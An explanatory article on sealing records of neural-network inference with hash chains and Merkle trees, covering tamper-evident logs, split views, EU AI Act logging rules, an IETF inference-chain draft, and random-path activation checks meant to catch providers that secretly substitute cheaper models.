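# Cryptographic records of neural-network inference: what hash chains and Merkle trees can and cannot prove about a model's computation

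## How a model produces an answer, and how hashes seal a record of it

Inference means running a trained neural network on new input, as when a chatbot answers a question. A cryptographic record of inference is a file about one or more of these runs that the company running the network seals with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Once someone outside the company has the hash, they can detect any later change to the file. The file may contain only the question and the answer, or it may include millions of the intermediate numbers the network computed to produce the answer.

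Most people use large language models through an API, which lets a program send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company chooses the hardware, software and model, and the customer sees only the reply and the bill. How far a sealed record can make up for this limited view depends on what happens on the server between prompt and reply.

### One run of a language model

The server first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. That table is part of the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every user and prompt. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights.

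The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In language models the layers mostly come in repeating units, transformer blocks, and Llama-2-70B has eighty. Each block takes in one list of numbers per token, mixes in information from the earlier tokens, and hands a list of the same length to the next block. The numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, they differ from prompt to prompt. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give the standard formula for one of them:

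a_j = φ( Σ_i w_ij · a_i )

Here a_j is the new activation, the a_i are the activations that feed into it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a simple fixed function. Suppose the incoming activations are 1, 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5, −1 and 2. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, the new activation is 0.5. Anyone who has the three inputs and the three weights can check this step by hand without knowing anything else about the network. Several methods for checking a record depend on being able to check a single step in this way.

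A run's execution trace is the sequence of all its activations. In Llama-2-70B, each block outputs 8,192 numbers per token, which adds up to more than 650,000 across all the blocks, and the arithmetic inside the blocks adds many more.

After the last block, a final layer turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the software divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to one. With three candidate tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 gives about 87%, 12% and 2%, which favours the top token more strongly. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

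The same model can give two different answers to the same prompt without anything being wrong. Providers add further variation by choosing the temperature, cutting off unlikely tokens, penalising repetition, and often putting a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) before the user's text. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for testing APIs from outside, providers usually document none of this.

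### Why anyone would want a record

A provider can save money at several points in the run, most obviously by changing the weights. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights of Llama-2-70B fill 140 gigabytes of memory on expensive chips. Quantization stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. At one byte per weight, it cuts the memory to 70 gigabytes and changes the results slightly. A smaller model is cheaper still. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list the swaps a provider might make without telling anyone: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy, a retrained variant, or a model from a different family.

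Some commercial endpoints appear to serve something other than the model they advertise (an endpoint is one address at which one provider sells one model). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that eleven produced text with a different distribution from that of the weights Meta had released. Unofficial resellers look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which guesses a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed, including two sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84%, while what the resellers sold under that name scored about 37%. Fingerprints give only probabilistic evidence,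 and Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports substitution without proving it. But the tool raised a false alarm in only 3% of cases in their controlled trial, and at that rate we would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 24 endpoints.

Lower precision is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized copies, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Tests that pool many replies do better. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask endpoints for random digits and strings, because each model produces them in characteristic patterns. They compared 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, and the test distinguished the two providers in 14 of them because of differences in quantization and low-level chip code. A provider with the right weights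 and unusual software can therefore be mistaken for one that is cheating.

A provider can also tamper with the prompt. Some endpoints in the *API-TAIL* experiments add their own system prompts, which are documented. A provider that didn't disclose its system prompt could use it to hide a model swap. When Cai and colleagues added a line before the prompt saying that the assistant was Meta's LLaMA, three unrelated models generally identified themselves as LLaMA. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on security hardware, warns that a provider might also quietly shorten the context window, the amount of text the model takes into account, when traffic is heavy.

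A provider that can recognise an audit's test questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Anchuri and colleagues mention a variant called "fairwashing", which matters more to regulators than to price-conscious customers. In fairwashing, a company shows auditors an unbiased model and runs a biased one for its users.

Testing from outside helps with some of this and costs little, but it has trouble detecting a provider that cheats only occasionally. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with a cheaper model answering one request in ten, *API-TAIL* detected its main substitutes in 33% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the settings. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected one other substitute, an earlier release of the same model. These tests also assess an endpoint as a whole. Because no single reply reveals partial substitution, checking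 a particular answer, such as one a hospital acted on, requires evidence about the run that produced it.

### Hashes, chains and commitments

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, the hash. The usual choice is SHA-256. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government specification, sets its output at 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing even a comma in the input produces an unrelated hash. The standard considers a hash function secure if finding a message with a given hash and finding two different messages with the same hash, called a collision, are both infeasible. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a hash can protect a record because nobody can find one.

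SHA-256 still resists collision attacks by a wide margin. The full function has 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions with fewer. The longest version for which anyone has produced a collision has 36 steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack on 39 steps, which nobody has carried out, would take work equal to about 2^98.7 evaluations of the reduced function, or roughly 5 × 10^29.

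A single hash can seal one file, but a provider that answers questions all day needs to seal a growing list of records. The simplest way to do this is with a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. If the provider later edits record 3, that record's hash no longer matches the copy in record 4. Correcting the copy changes the hash of record 4, which then no longer matches the copy in record 5, and so on to the end of the list. The provider can't make the chain consistent again without changing the last hash, so anyone else who holds a copy of the original last hash can detect the edit. If only the provider holds a copy, it can rebuild the chain from record 3 onward without being detected.

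A hash used this way is a commitment, a short value that fixes data the committer can reveal later but not change. If the data are easy to guess, like a yes or a no, an outsider could hash both possibilities and see which one matches, so a committer who wants secrecy adds a long random string before hashing. The prover is the party that ran the model and makes a claim about the run, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. In most cases here, the prover is the provider, and the verifier may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

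### A Merkle tree with eight leaves

A hash chain is inefficient when the verifier wants to see a single record. To link record 3 to the last hash of a million-record chain, the prover has to send every record from the third onward. The problem is worse for an execution trace, which can contain millions of numbers when the verifier may want to see only ten.

To build a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the prover hashes each item to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. That value, called the root, commits the prover to every item below it.

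Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so take a toy with two digits. To hash an item, multiply it by 7, add 1 and keep the last two digits. To hash a pair, take 3 times the left value plus 7 times the right value plus 2, and again keep the last two digits. Eight activations, rounded to whole numbers, give this tree, in which each value in the upper three rows stands over the two that produced it:

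```
root                  66
              06              78
          69      71      03      81
leaves  85  16  50  17  18  21  22  59
data    12  45  07  88  31  60  03  94
```

For example, the item 60 gives 7 × 60 + 1 = 421, so its leaf is 21. The neighbouring leaf is 18, and the pair gives 3 × 18 + 7 × 21 + 2 = 203, so their parent is 03. The prover publishes the root, 66, and keeps the other values.

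Later the verifier asks for the sixth item. The prover answers with an opening, which consists of the item itself, 60, and the three values the verifier needs to compute the root from it: 18 (the leaf beside the item's own), 81 (the value beside the two leaves' parent) and 06 (the value for the whole left half). The verifier computes 21 from 60, 03 from 18 and 21, 78 from 03 and 81, and finally 66 from 06 and 78. This matches the published root, and the other seven items have stayed private.

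Now suppose the prover changes the sixth item to 61 after publishing the root. Its leaf becomes 28. With the same three siblings, the verifier computes 52, then 25, then a root of 95. The published root is 66, so the verifier rejects the opening.

The proof's security depends on the hash function, because the prover supplies the siblings and could supply false ones. In the toy example, if the prover replaces 81 with 60, the altered item 61 gives 28, 52, 78 and then 66, which matches the root, so the forgery passes. Finding that false sibling takes a minute of arithmetic because there are only a hundred possible hashes, whereas with SHA-256 the prover would have to find a collision.

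A practical tree must also hash items and pairs differently, as the toy does, so that a prover can't present two hashes from the middle of the tree as an item at the bottom. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the specification for public logs of website certificates, specifies one byte to put in front of the data when hashing an item and a different byte when hashing a pair.

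Each doubling of the number of leaves adds one hash to the opening, so eight leaves need three hashes and a million leaves need 20 (2^20 is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes per hash, the opening for a million leaves is 640 bytes. The root is 32 bytes regardless of the number of leaves.

The designer chooses what data the root covers. Tinfoil commits to a model's weights, so a 32-byte root fixes 140 gigabytes of data. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its reference model in advance. With each answer, it also commits to the logits used to choose each token, which requires storing about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the run into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary between them, using a commitment other than a Merkle tree for the activation values themselves. Anchuri and colleagues commit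 to the whole execution trace.

### Six claims that people want a record to support

Going from "the record has a valid seal" to "the right model gave this answer" involves at least six separate claims, which are easy to confuse.

1. Nobody has changed the record since the provider sealed it.

2. The record is complete: it covers every run that it ought to cover. A run that the provider never wrote down has no hash, and its absence breaks nothing in the chain or the tree.

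3. Each step follows from the one before. Every activation in the trace is what the formula gives for the activations that feed into it, either exactly or within the small rounding differences between one chip and another.

4. The committed weights produced the answer. A provider can commit to one set of weights, run another, and record a trace in which every step is correct arithmetic for the set it ran.

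5. Those weights are the advertised model. The root of a cheap model's weights is as valid a root as any other. Lim and Yong put it neatly: "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name."

6. The answer is good. The advertised model, run without a single error, can still produce a false statement or bad advice.

The hash alone supports only the first, and only if someone outside the company holds the root or the last hash of the chain. This is because a hash function accepts any bytes. The eight "activations" in the tree above came from no network, yet the tree still sealed them. In a real system, the prover could invent a trace or copy one from another model, then open any part of it, and every hash would match. Lim and Yong describe sealing in their own protocol as "a commitment step, not a correctness proof".

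Sealing is still useful because it commits the prover to one record before the prover knows which part anyone will check. Checking the record requires something more, which can be repeating some or all of the arithmetic, a succinct proof (a short cryptographic proof that a whole computation was correct), or hardware that certifies the software running on it.

Which claims matter depends on what the verifier suspects. A customer who suspects that a cheaper model produced one answer needs the third, fourth and fifth claims for that answer, but not the second. An auditor who suspects that a company keeps a special model for inspections does need the second, because the company has most reason to omit the runs that would expose it.

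## The case for a tamper-evident log of inputs and outputs

The cheapest record ignores the arithmetic inside the model. For each call, the provider writes down a call number, the time, the model's name, a hash of the prompt, a hash of the reply and the hash of the previous entry, and signs the whole. With H for a hash function such as SHA-256, the nth entry and its hash are:

e_n = (n, time, model name, H(prompt), H(reply), h_{n−1})

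h_n = H(e_n)

A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check, so a provider that signs an entry can't later disown it. Every hour or day, the provider also builds a Merkle tree over its entries and publishes the root.

The software can be very simple. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version that keeps one event per line in a text file. Each line contains a SHA-256 hash of the event and the previous hash, and a checking function replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

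The best argument for a tamper-evident log of inputs and outputs is how much it provides for so little storage and computation. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that chains a user's chatbot conversations. The security data added about 190 bytes to 21 kilobytes of text, or 0.9%, and each cryptographic operation took at most a few milliseconds. By comparison, storing the outputs of Llama-2-70B's blocks would take about 1.3 megabytes per token. A log of text also works the same way for every model and chip, and doesn't require the provider to reveal its weights.

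A log of inputs and outputs is enough for many disputes, because they are about what the chatbot wrote. Xing and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, two lawsuits whose plaintiffs submitted whole conversations as evidence that a chatbot had contributed to harm. To establish that such conversations are genuine, courts still rely on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that the platform has not altered its logs. With a signed log, a customer could produce the conversation and anyone could check it against a root published at the time.

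The log doesn't have to contain the conversation itself. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) do, stores hashes in place of sensitive values. This lets the operator disclose a value later without keeping personal data in bulk.

### Timestamps that the timekeeper can't fake

The design grew out of the problem of proving when a digital document was written. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a digital equivalent of an inventor's bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. They started from a service that keeps a dated copy of every file it receives. Customers can keep the contents private by sending a hash instead of the file, and the service doesn't need to store anything if it returns a signed certificate with the date. But a dishonest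 service could still sign a false date.

Their remedy was to link the certificates. Each certificate contains its own number, the time, the customer's identity and the file's hash. It also contains the same details from the previous certificate and a further hash that depends on all the earlier ones. The service tells each customer who came next. A sceptic can ask that next customer for their certificate, which must contain the hash of the disputed file, and then check with the customer after that. The service can't insert a file into last month's sequence because other people already hold last month's certificates. It could still invent an entire chain, with accomplices as the customers, "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

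An invented chain is useless once the latest hash has been published, because it would have to end in that hash. The company Surety, which has run a chain on these principles since 1995, was still printing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) later stated the principle in general terms. You can show that a document existed before a given moment by causing an observable event that depends on it. You can show that it was created after a given moment by including something nobody could have predicted before then. In an inference log, publishing a root shows that the record of every call below it already existed. Prompts from customers the provider doesn't control show that the records containing them were made after the prompts arrived, because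 the provider couldn't have hashed them earlier.

An entry's date is also the reply's date only if the server writes the entry as part of answering. Haber and Stornetta gave the example of a telephone switch that needs linking data from the last call before it can connect the next one.

### Proving that a log has only grown

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the party keeping the log is completely untrustworthy. Clients send it events, it signs a new commitment after each one, and auditors demand proof that a given event is in the log and that today's log still contains everything yesterday's did. A hash chain can prove both, but its proof for a random event in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes, while the proof from Crosby and Wallach's tree took 3 kilobytes. Their software logged 1,750 events a second on one processor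 core, or about 150 million a day.

Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree for public logs of the certificates that authenticate websites, so that a site's owner can spot a certificate they never ordered. Laurie and colleagues call the two proofs an inclusion proof and a consistency proof.

An inclusion proof is a Merkle opening for a log that is still growing. Take the toy hash and the eight numbers from the earlier tree, and treat the numbers as log entries arriving in order. At noon there are six. The first four give 06, as before, and the fifth and sixth give 03. There are no later entries yet, so 03 joins 06 directly, and the noon root is 3 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 2 = 41. To prove to the customer whose entry is sixth, 60, that the log includes it, the provider sends 18 and 06, along with the entry's position and the size of the log, which fix the order of each pair. The customer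 works upwards as before, from 21 to 03 and then to 41, which matches the noon root.

By evening the log has eight entries, and the provider publishes the root 66. An auditor who holds both roots wants to know whether the first six entries are still the same. The provider sends 06, 03 and 81, and the auditor uses them as follows:

1. 06 and 03 give 41, the noon root, so these two values cover everything in the log at noon.
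2. 03 and 81 give 78.
3. 06 and 78 give 66, the evening root.

The same 06 and 03 lie under both roots, so all six entries must be in the evening log, unchanged and in the same order. The auditor has established this without seeing any of the entries.

Suppose the provider changed 60 to 61 during the afternoon, which makes the evening root 95. The altered pair hashes to 52 instead of 03. If the provider sends 52, the auditor reaches 95 in the third step but gets 84 instead of 41 in the first. If it sends 03, the auditor gets 41 in the first step but 66 instead of 95 in the third. With real hashes, the provider would need a collision to match both roots. For a log of a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

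Crosby and Wallach also showed how to make such a log searchable by labelling each node of the tree with a summary of the entries below it and including the labels in the hashes. Applied to inference, this would let an auditor request every call logged under one model's name, with a proof that none was left out. All these guarantees depend on somebody asking for the proofs. If a provider knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper with the entries under it undetected.

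### What European law asks for

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and oversee its use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hashes or signatures, so an ordinary log file that isn't tamper-evident can satisfy its wording.

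Technical standards could add a requirement for sealing, but the drafts do not seem to include one. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, describes the two drafts on logging, EN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970. The summary covers what to log, secure backups and control over who may read, write or delete the logs, but does not mention hash chains. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither standard was final.

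These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (in fields such as employment, education and migration) and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

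Some researchers doubt that even a tamper-evident log of calls would be enough for Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over what the people and the system are each responsible for, and a list of inputs, outputs and model versions doesn't capture that confusion.

### Two logs for two audiences

Both proofs can succeed even if the provider keeps two logs, which is called a split view. It could show its customers the log with root 66 and a regulator the one with root 95. Each side would receive valid proofs, and neither would discover the discrepancy unless they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues concede that a split view defeats the auditing in their specification, and that users therefore have to "treat each log as a trusted third party". They name a countermeasure, "gossip", in which users compare the signed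 roots they have received, but they don't specify how it should work.

The defense is to make sure that someone sees both roots, because two different roots signed by the provider for the same log size prove that it cheated. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients immediately send each signed commitment to the auditors, and one honest auditor who receives and checks them all is enough to detect the cheating.

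An outside witness can do this routinely by storing the last root it accepted and signing a new one only after verifying a consistency proof. If customers and regulators accept only roots with the witness's signature, the provider can't maintain a second log without the witness's help. A plain timestamping service gives weaker protection because it will date any hash it receives, including two conflicting roots. Timestamps on roots, which *Mandato* uses, show when the operator had a particular root but can't show that the operator had no others.

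The witness could be corrupt as well. To guard against this, Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's hash to seed a random number generator that selects who must sign. If half of the possible signers are corrupt and 40 signatures are required, a cheat would have to try about 2^40 hashes, or roughly a trillion, before finding one that selects only accomplices.

Xing and colleagues use gossip on a smaller scale, among a single user's devices. The devices exchange signed roots, so they can detect a server that shows different histories to a phone and a laptop. This wouldn't reveal a separate log kept for a regulator, because the regulator isn't part of the exchange.

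Independent witnesses can solve the problem of split views. But they receive only roots and consistency proofs, which look the same whether or not the log's entries are true or complete.

### Calls that nobody logged

Numbering the entries helps reveal when a provider has cut off the end of its log. A chain that stops at entry 900 is as valid as one that stops at entry 1,000, so a checker that only replays the file would accept the shortened log. But a customer with a signed entry numbered 950 can show that something is missing. Numbering doesn't expose a call that the provider answered but never logged, because the provider assigns the numbers and such a call never gets one.

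In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. The timestamp is a receipt that records the log operator's promise to include the certificate within a fixed period. Anyone holding it can ask for an inclusion proof after that period, and if the operator can't produce one, the timestamp is evidence of the broken promise. The designers want browsers eventually to refuse certificates that no log has accepted, which would force issuers to log every certificate.

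The same rule could work for inference. If a customer's software rejected every reply without a receipt, and later checked that each receipt's entry was in the log, the provider couldn't leave out that customer's calls without being caught. The software could check the log in the background, so it wouldn't delay the reply.

This protects only calls where someone outside the company wants a receipt. A company that uses a model to screen its own job applicants has no customer to ask for one, and the applicants may not know that a model was involved. An auditor may also suspect that the company uses a special model during inspections, but the ordinary runs that would expose it may belong to users who never asked for receipts. If enough ordinary users do keep receipts, the auditor can collect some and look for the matching log entries.

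*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gets completeness in a narrower setting, an AI agent's use of tools such as a search engine or an email program. The software that carries out each call issues exactly one signed receipt for it, and the agent can't reach the tools any other way, so comparing the agent's final report with the receipts exposes both invented and omitted calls. The equivalent for a provider would be a counter it doesn't control, placed where every request has to pass.

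*Mandato* goes further and states that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". The integrity claim seems right as long as the auditor has the timestamped roots, but the completeness claim can hold only for actions that passed through the logging software.

### True hashes, false labels

A provider can also log a call and write something false about it. *AuditWeave* (2026), another hash-chained log for AI-assisted work, explicitly assumes honest recording, since its chain "attests to what was recorded" and can't establish whether the recording was accurate. Receipts deal with part of this problem. A customer has the prompt and the reply, so they can hash both, compare the results with the receipt, check the time against their own clock, and object at once if something is wrong.

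A log of inputs and outputs can't be used to verify which model produced a reply. If a reseller answers with GLM-4-9B and logs the reply as GPT-5, the prompt hash, the reply hash and the time are all correct. The customer does gain a signed statement that the reply came from GPT-5, which the reseller can't withdraw if a leaked configuration file or a statistical test later points to another model. That statement could matter a great deal in court, but evidence of the swap has to come from outside the log. So does evidence of a system prompt that the provider adds and keeps hidden from the customer.

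This gap prompted a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes three linked records for AI agents. The first covers who delegated a task to whom, the second contains hashes of what the agents produced, and the third, the inference chain, is meant to show how they produced it. The draft calls passing off one model as another "Model Masquerading" and describes it as "undetectable by content hashes alone", because an output's hash is the same whichever model wrote it.

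Each entry in the inference chain therefore comes with separate evidence about the computation. This can be a succinct proof that weights with a given hash turned this input into this output, an attestation (a statement signed by a processor about the software it loaded), or both. Every entry must have these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| type | proof, attestation or both |
| sub | identity of the agent that ran the model |
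| model_fingerprint | hash of the weights and architecture |
| model_id | readable name and version of the model |
| output_hash | hash of the output |
| intent_entry_ref | position of the same output in the second record |
| iat | time at which the evidence was generated |
| inference_digest | cumulative hash used for the Merkle tree |
| inference_sig | signature over that hash |

The entries with proofs or attestations also contain the evidence and a hash of the input, which prevents an agent from attaching old evidence to a new output. The full entries go into an append-only registry. Their Merkle root, inference_root, goes into the access token, which an agent presents when it makes a request to another service. The service can fetch a single entry, check it against the root, verify the proof or attestation, and confirm that the output hash matches the one in the second record.

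One of the draft's sample rules rejects a session if any model output in the second record lacks an entry in the inference chain. The rule would not detect an output missing from both records.

The proposal has no official standing. It is an individual draft by employees of JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefonica and Aryaka, and its first version, from March 2026, was due to expire on 19 September. The relevant working group's page, IETF's *Secure Patterns for Internet CrEdentials (spice)*, listed the draft without marking it as a candidate for adoption, a status it gave another draft. A system called AFiR is the first to use inference_root in production, according to Rotzin's own account in *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another individual draft.

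Producing evidence for every entry also takes longer than keeping a log. Krishnan and colleagues expect a proof to take minutes to hours per run, and they recommend attestation for anything interactive, where it adds milliseconds. They suggest requiring attestation when an agent makes financial decisions, and both attestation and a proof in the most critical cases. Their policy omits the inference chain for low-risk and medium-risk operations, so a service handling those calls must rely on the provider's claim about which model ran.

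## The case for sealing the activations and opening a random few

A provider that logs only prompts and replies can name any model it likes, because nothing in the entry depends on the weights. Activations do depend on the weights, so the provider can publish a commitment to its weights in advance and, with each answer, a commitment to the execution trace. A verifier can then ask the provider to open a few matching pieces of both, repeat that part of the arithmetic, and compare the result with the recorded one.

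A small network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output neuron shows why this works. A neuron is a unit that computes one activation, and here φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The prompt sets the inputs to 1 and 2. Neuron A has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 3. Neuron B has weights 2 and −0.5, so its activation is 1. The output neuron subtracts B's activation from A's, which gives 2.

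Suppose the provider wants to report 5. If it writes 5 in the trace and changes nothing else, the check at the output fails, because 3 − 1 is 2. It can fix that by changing A to 6, since 6 − 1 is 5, but then the check at A fails, because the inputs give 3. The provider can't change the inputs, which come from the prompt, or the weights, which it has already committed to. It can move the false step to another part of the trace but can't remove it.

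The same holds for a network of any size. If the inputs are right but the output is wrong, at least one step must fail its check. Checking every step would mean running the model, so the approach is only useful if a few checks have a reasonable chance of finding a false step.

### The size of the record

The outputs of the blocks are a natural minimum to seal. Each of Llama-2-70B's 80 blocks outputs 8,192 numbers per token, which at two bytes per number comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token across all the blocks. A prompt and reply totalling 1,000 tokens produce about 1.3 gigabytes, all sealed under one 32-byte root. A service that handled a million such exchanges a day would produce about 1.3 petabytes per day.

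The provider has to store all these numbers for as long as it might face an audit, unless it can recompute them bit for bit. A single rounding difference would change the hash.

Sealing the intermediate numbers inside the blocks takes far more space. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts them at about 35 megabytes per token for Llama-2-13B, whereas one vector per block would take 0.4 megabytes. A designer can save some space by leaving out values that can be computed from others. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, seals the numbers that enter each matrix multiplication, the block outputs and the final activations. It doesn't seal the logits, since the checking procedure can recompute them from the final activations and the committed weights. Each value also has a fixed address in the Merkle tree, so the provider can't open a number from one layer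 as if it belonged to another.

The digest is far shorter than the data it seals, so astronomically many possible traces fit the same digest. The claim that "a consistent trace exists" behind it is therefore trivially true, as *FlashProve-Next* warns. A useful protocol has to establish that the provider actually had a particular trace when it published the digest.

### A path from the answer back to the prompt

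Anchuri and colleagues check a single chain of neurons that runs through the whole network. Their protocol has six steps:

1. When training ends, a commitment to the model's weights goes into a public repository. The protocol assumes that this commitment is correct.
2. The provider runs the model on a prompt and sends the output, together with a commitment to the whole trace.
3. The verifier replies with a random challenge.
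4. The challenge selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
5. For each neuron on this path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
6. The verifier checks every opening against the two commitments and then checks that a_j = φ( Σ_i w_ij · a_i ) at each neuron. It accepts the output only if every check passes.

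In the small network, the path starts at the output neuron, where the forged trace passes the check, and then goes to A or B with equal probability. At A, the verifier finds a 6 where the inputs give 3 and rejects the output. At B, it finds nothing wrong, so checking one path detects this forgery half the time.

A simpler test would pick neurons at random from anywhere in the trace and check each on its own. Anchuri and colleagues found that this tends to miss substitutions, because the activations of two models typically diverge only in the late layers. A check in an early layer will probably pass even when the output is wrong. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't alter.

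### What the theorem covers

The formal guarantee protects against a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues call this "other-model soundness" and derive it from two conditions in their Theorem 1.

The condition on the models is trace separation. Whenever the outputs of the advertised model and the substitute differ by at least some threshold, their traces must also differ by at least some threshold, except with probability ε_sep. The condition on the test is that it accepts a trace that far from the genuine one with probability at most ε_tst. If both hold, the probability ε of accepting a substitute's output satisfies

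ε ≤ ε_tst + ε_sep

The proof is that a substitute can pass only if its trace lies close to the genuine one, which has probability at most ε_sep, or if its trace is far away and the test fails to detect it, which has probability at most ε_tst.

A designer can estimate both errors by experiment. Anchuri and colleagues suggest running many prompts through the genuine model and five to ten substitutes, such as quantized, pruned or retrained versions, and recording how far apart the outputs and the traces are. The designer then runs the path test repeatedly on each distant trace and counts how often it wrongly accepts. Anchuri and colleagues give example targets of 0.01 for ε_sep and 0.05 for ε_tst, at which the test would accept at most 6% of substituted answers.

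The bound applies only to substitutes whose outputs differ enough from the advertised model's. A quantized copy that gives nearly the same output could fall below the threshold. The result also depends on which substitutes were tested, since a model unlike any of them might behave differently.

Even so, a limited guarantee would cover several common worries. A provider that wants to save money is more likely to use an existing cheap model than to invent a trace, and one that wants to avoid refusals is more likely to use a model that has been retrained. Anchuri and colleagues cite research showing that retraining on as few as 100 examples can remove a model's safety training, at a cost of under $200 for a model with 70 billion weights. A provider might also have an auditor's certificate that one model learned only from licensed data, but serve a better model trained on material it had no right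 to use.

### Experiments on two kinds of network

To test for trace separation, Anchuri and colleagues took the activations entering a layer in the genuine model and in a substitute, applied the genuine weights to both, and measured the absolute difference between the results, which they call the separation value.

They began with ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One copy distinguished dogs from cats, and the other distinguished dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 dog pictures, with 50 random paths for each, the lowest average separation along any path was 0.070. The copies differed very little in the first layer, probably because both had learned the same basic visual features, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Two classifiers trained for the same task, but with different dog photographs, were separated by at least 0.081.

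The language-model experiment compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model Meta made it from. Their weights differ by only about 5% on average. Over 25 short texts, the mean separation was 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks and 0.267 in the last, with a median of about 0.105. This is a harder and more realistic case than cats and squirrels, but one pair of models is a small sample. The experiment also doesn't cover quantized copies, which are among the substitutes a provider would be most tempted to use.

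A verifier also can't measure the separation value, because it doesn't have the genuine model's activations. It compares each neuron's value in the trace with the value computed from that neuron's inputs in the same trace. In the small network, the forged output of 5 differs from the genuine output by 3, but it passes its check because it is consistent with the altered value of A. Large separation values therefore show that two traces differ, but they are only indirect evidence that a path test would detect the difference. Anchuri and colleagues offer more direct evidence, stating that their test never failed when they compared models with very different behaviour.

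### Forged traces

A provider could also use a substitute's output and make up a trace to match. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, each with full knowledge of the genuine weights. The first used gradient descent, the optimisation method used in training, to search for activations that would produce the desired output. The second worked backwards from the output by inverting the layers. The third swapped the most and least likely tokens in the genuine output and adjusted early activations to fit.

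None of them reproduced the genuine activations. On Llama-2-7B, the search never got below a separation of 0.37 in about 3.5 million path evaluations. The token swap came much closer, with a minimum of 0.031.

The backward method was tested only on a tiny network that identifies iris species, and its success depended on how much error the verifier tolerated. With a tolerance of 0.0001, none of the 120 forged traces passed at every layer. About 12% passed at 0.01, and 73% at 0.1. A verifier that has to allow for rounding differences between chips therefore also makes forgery easier.

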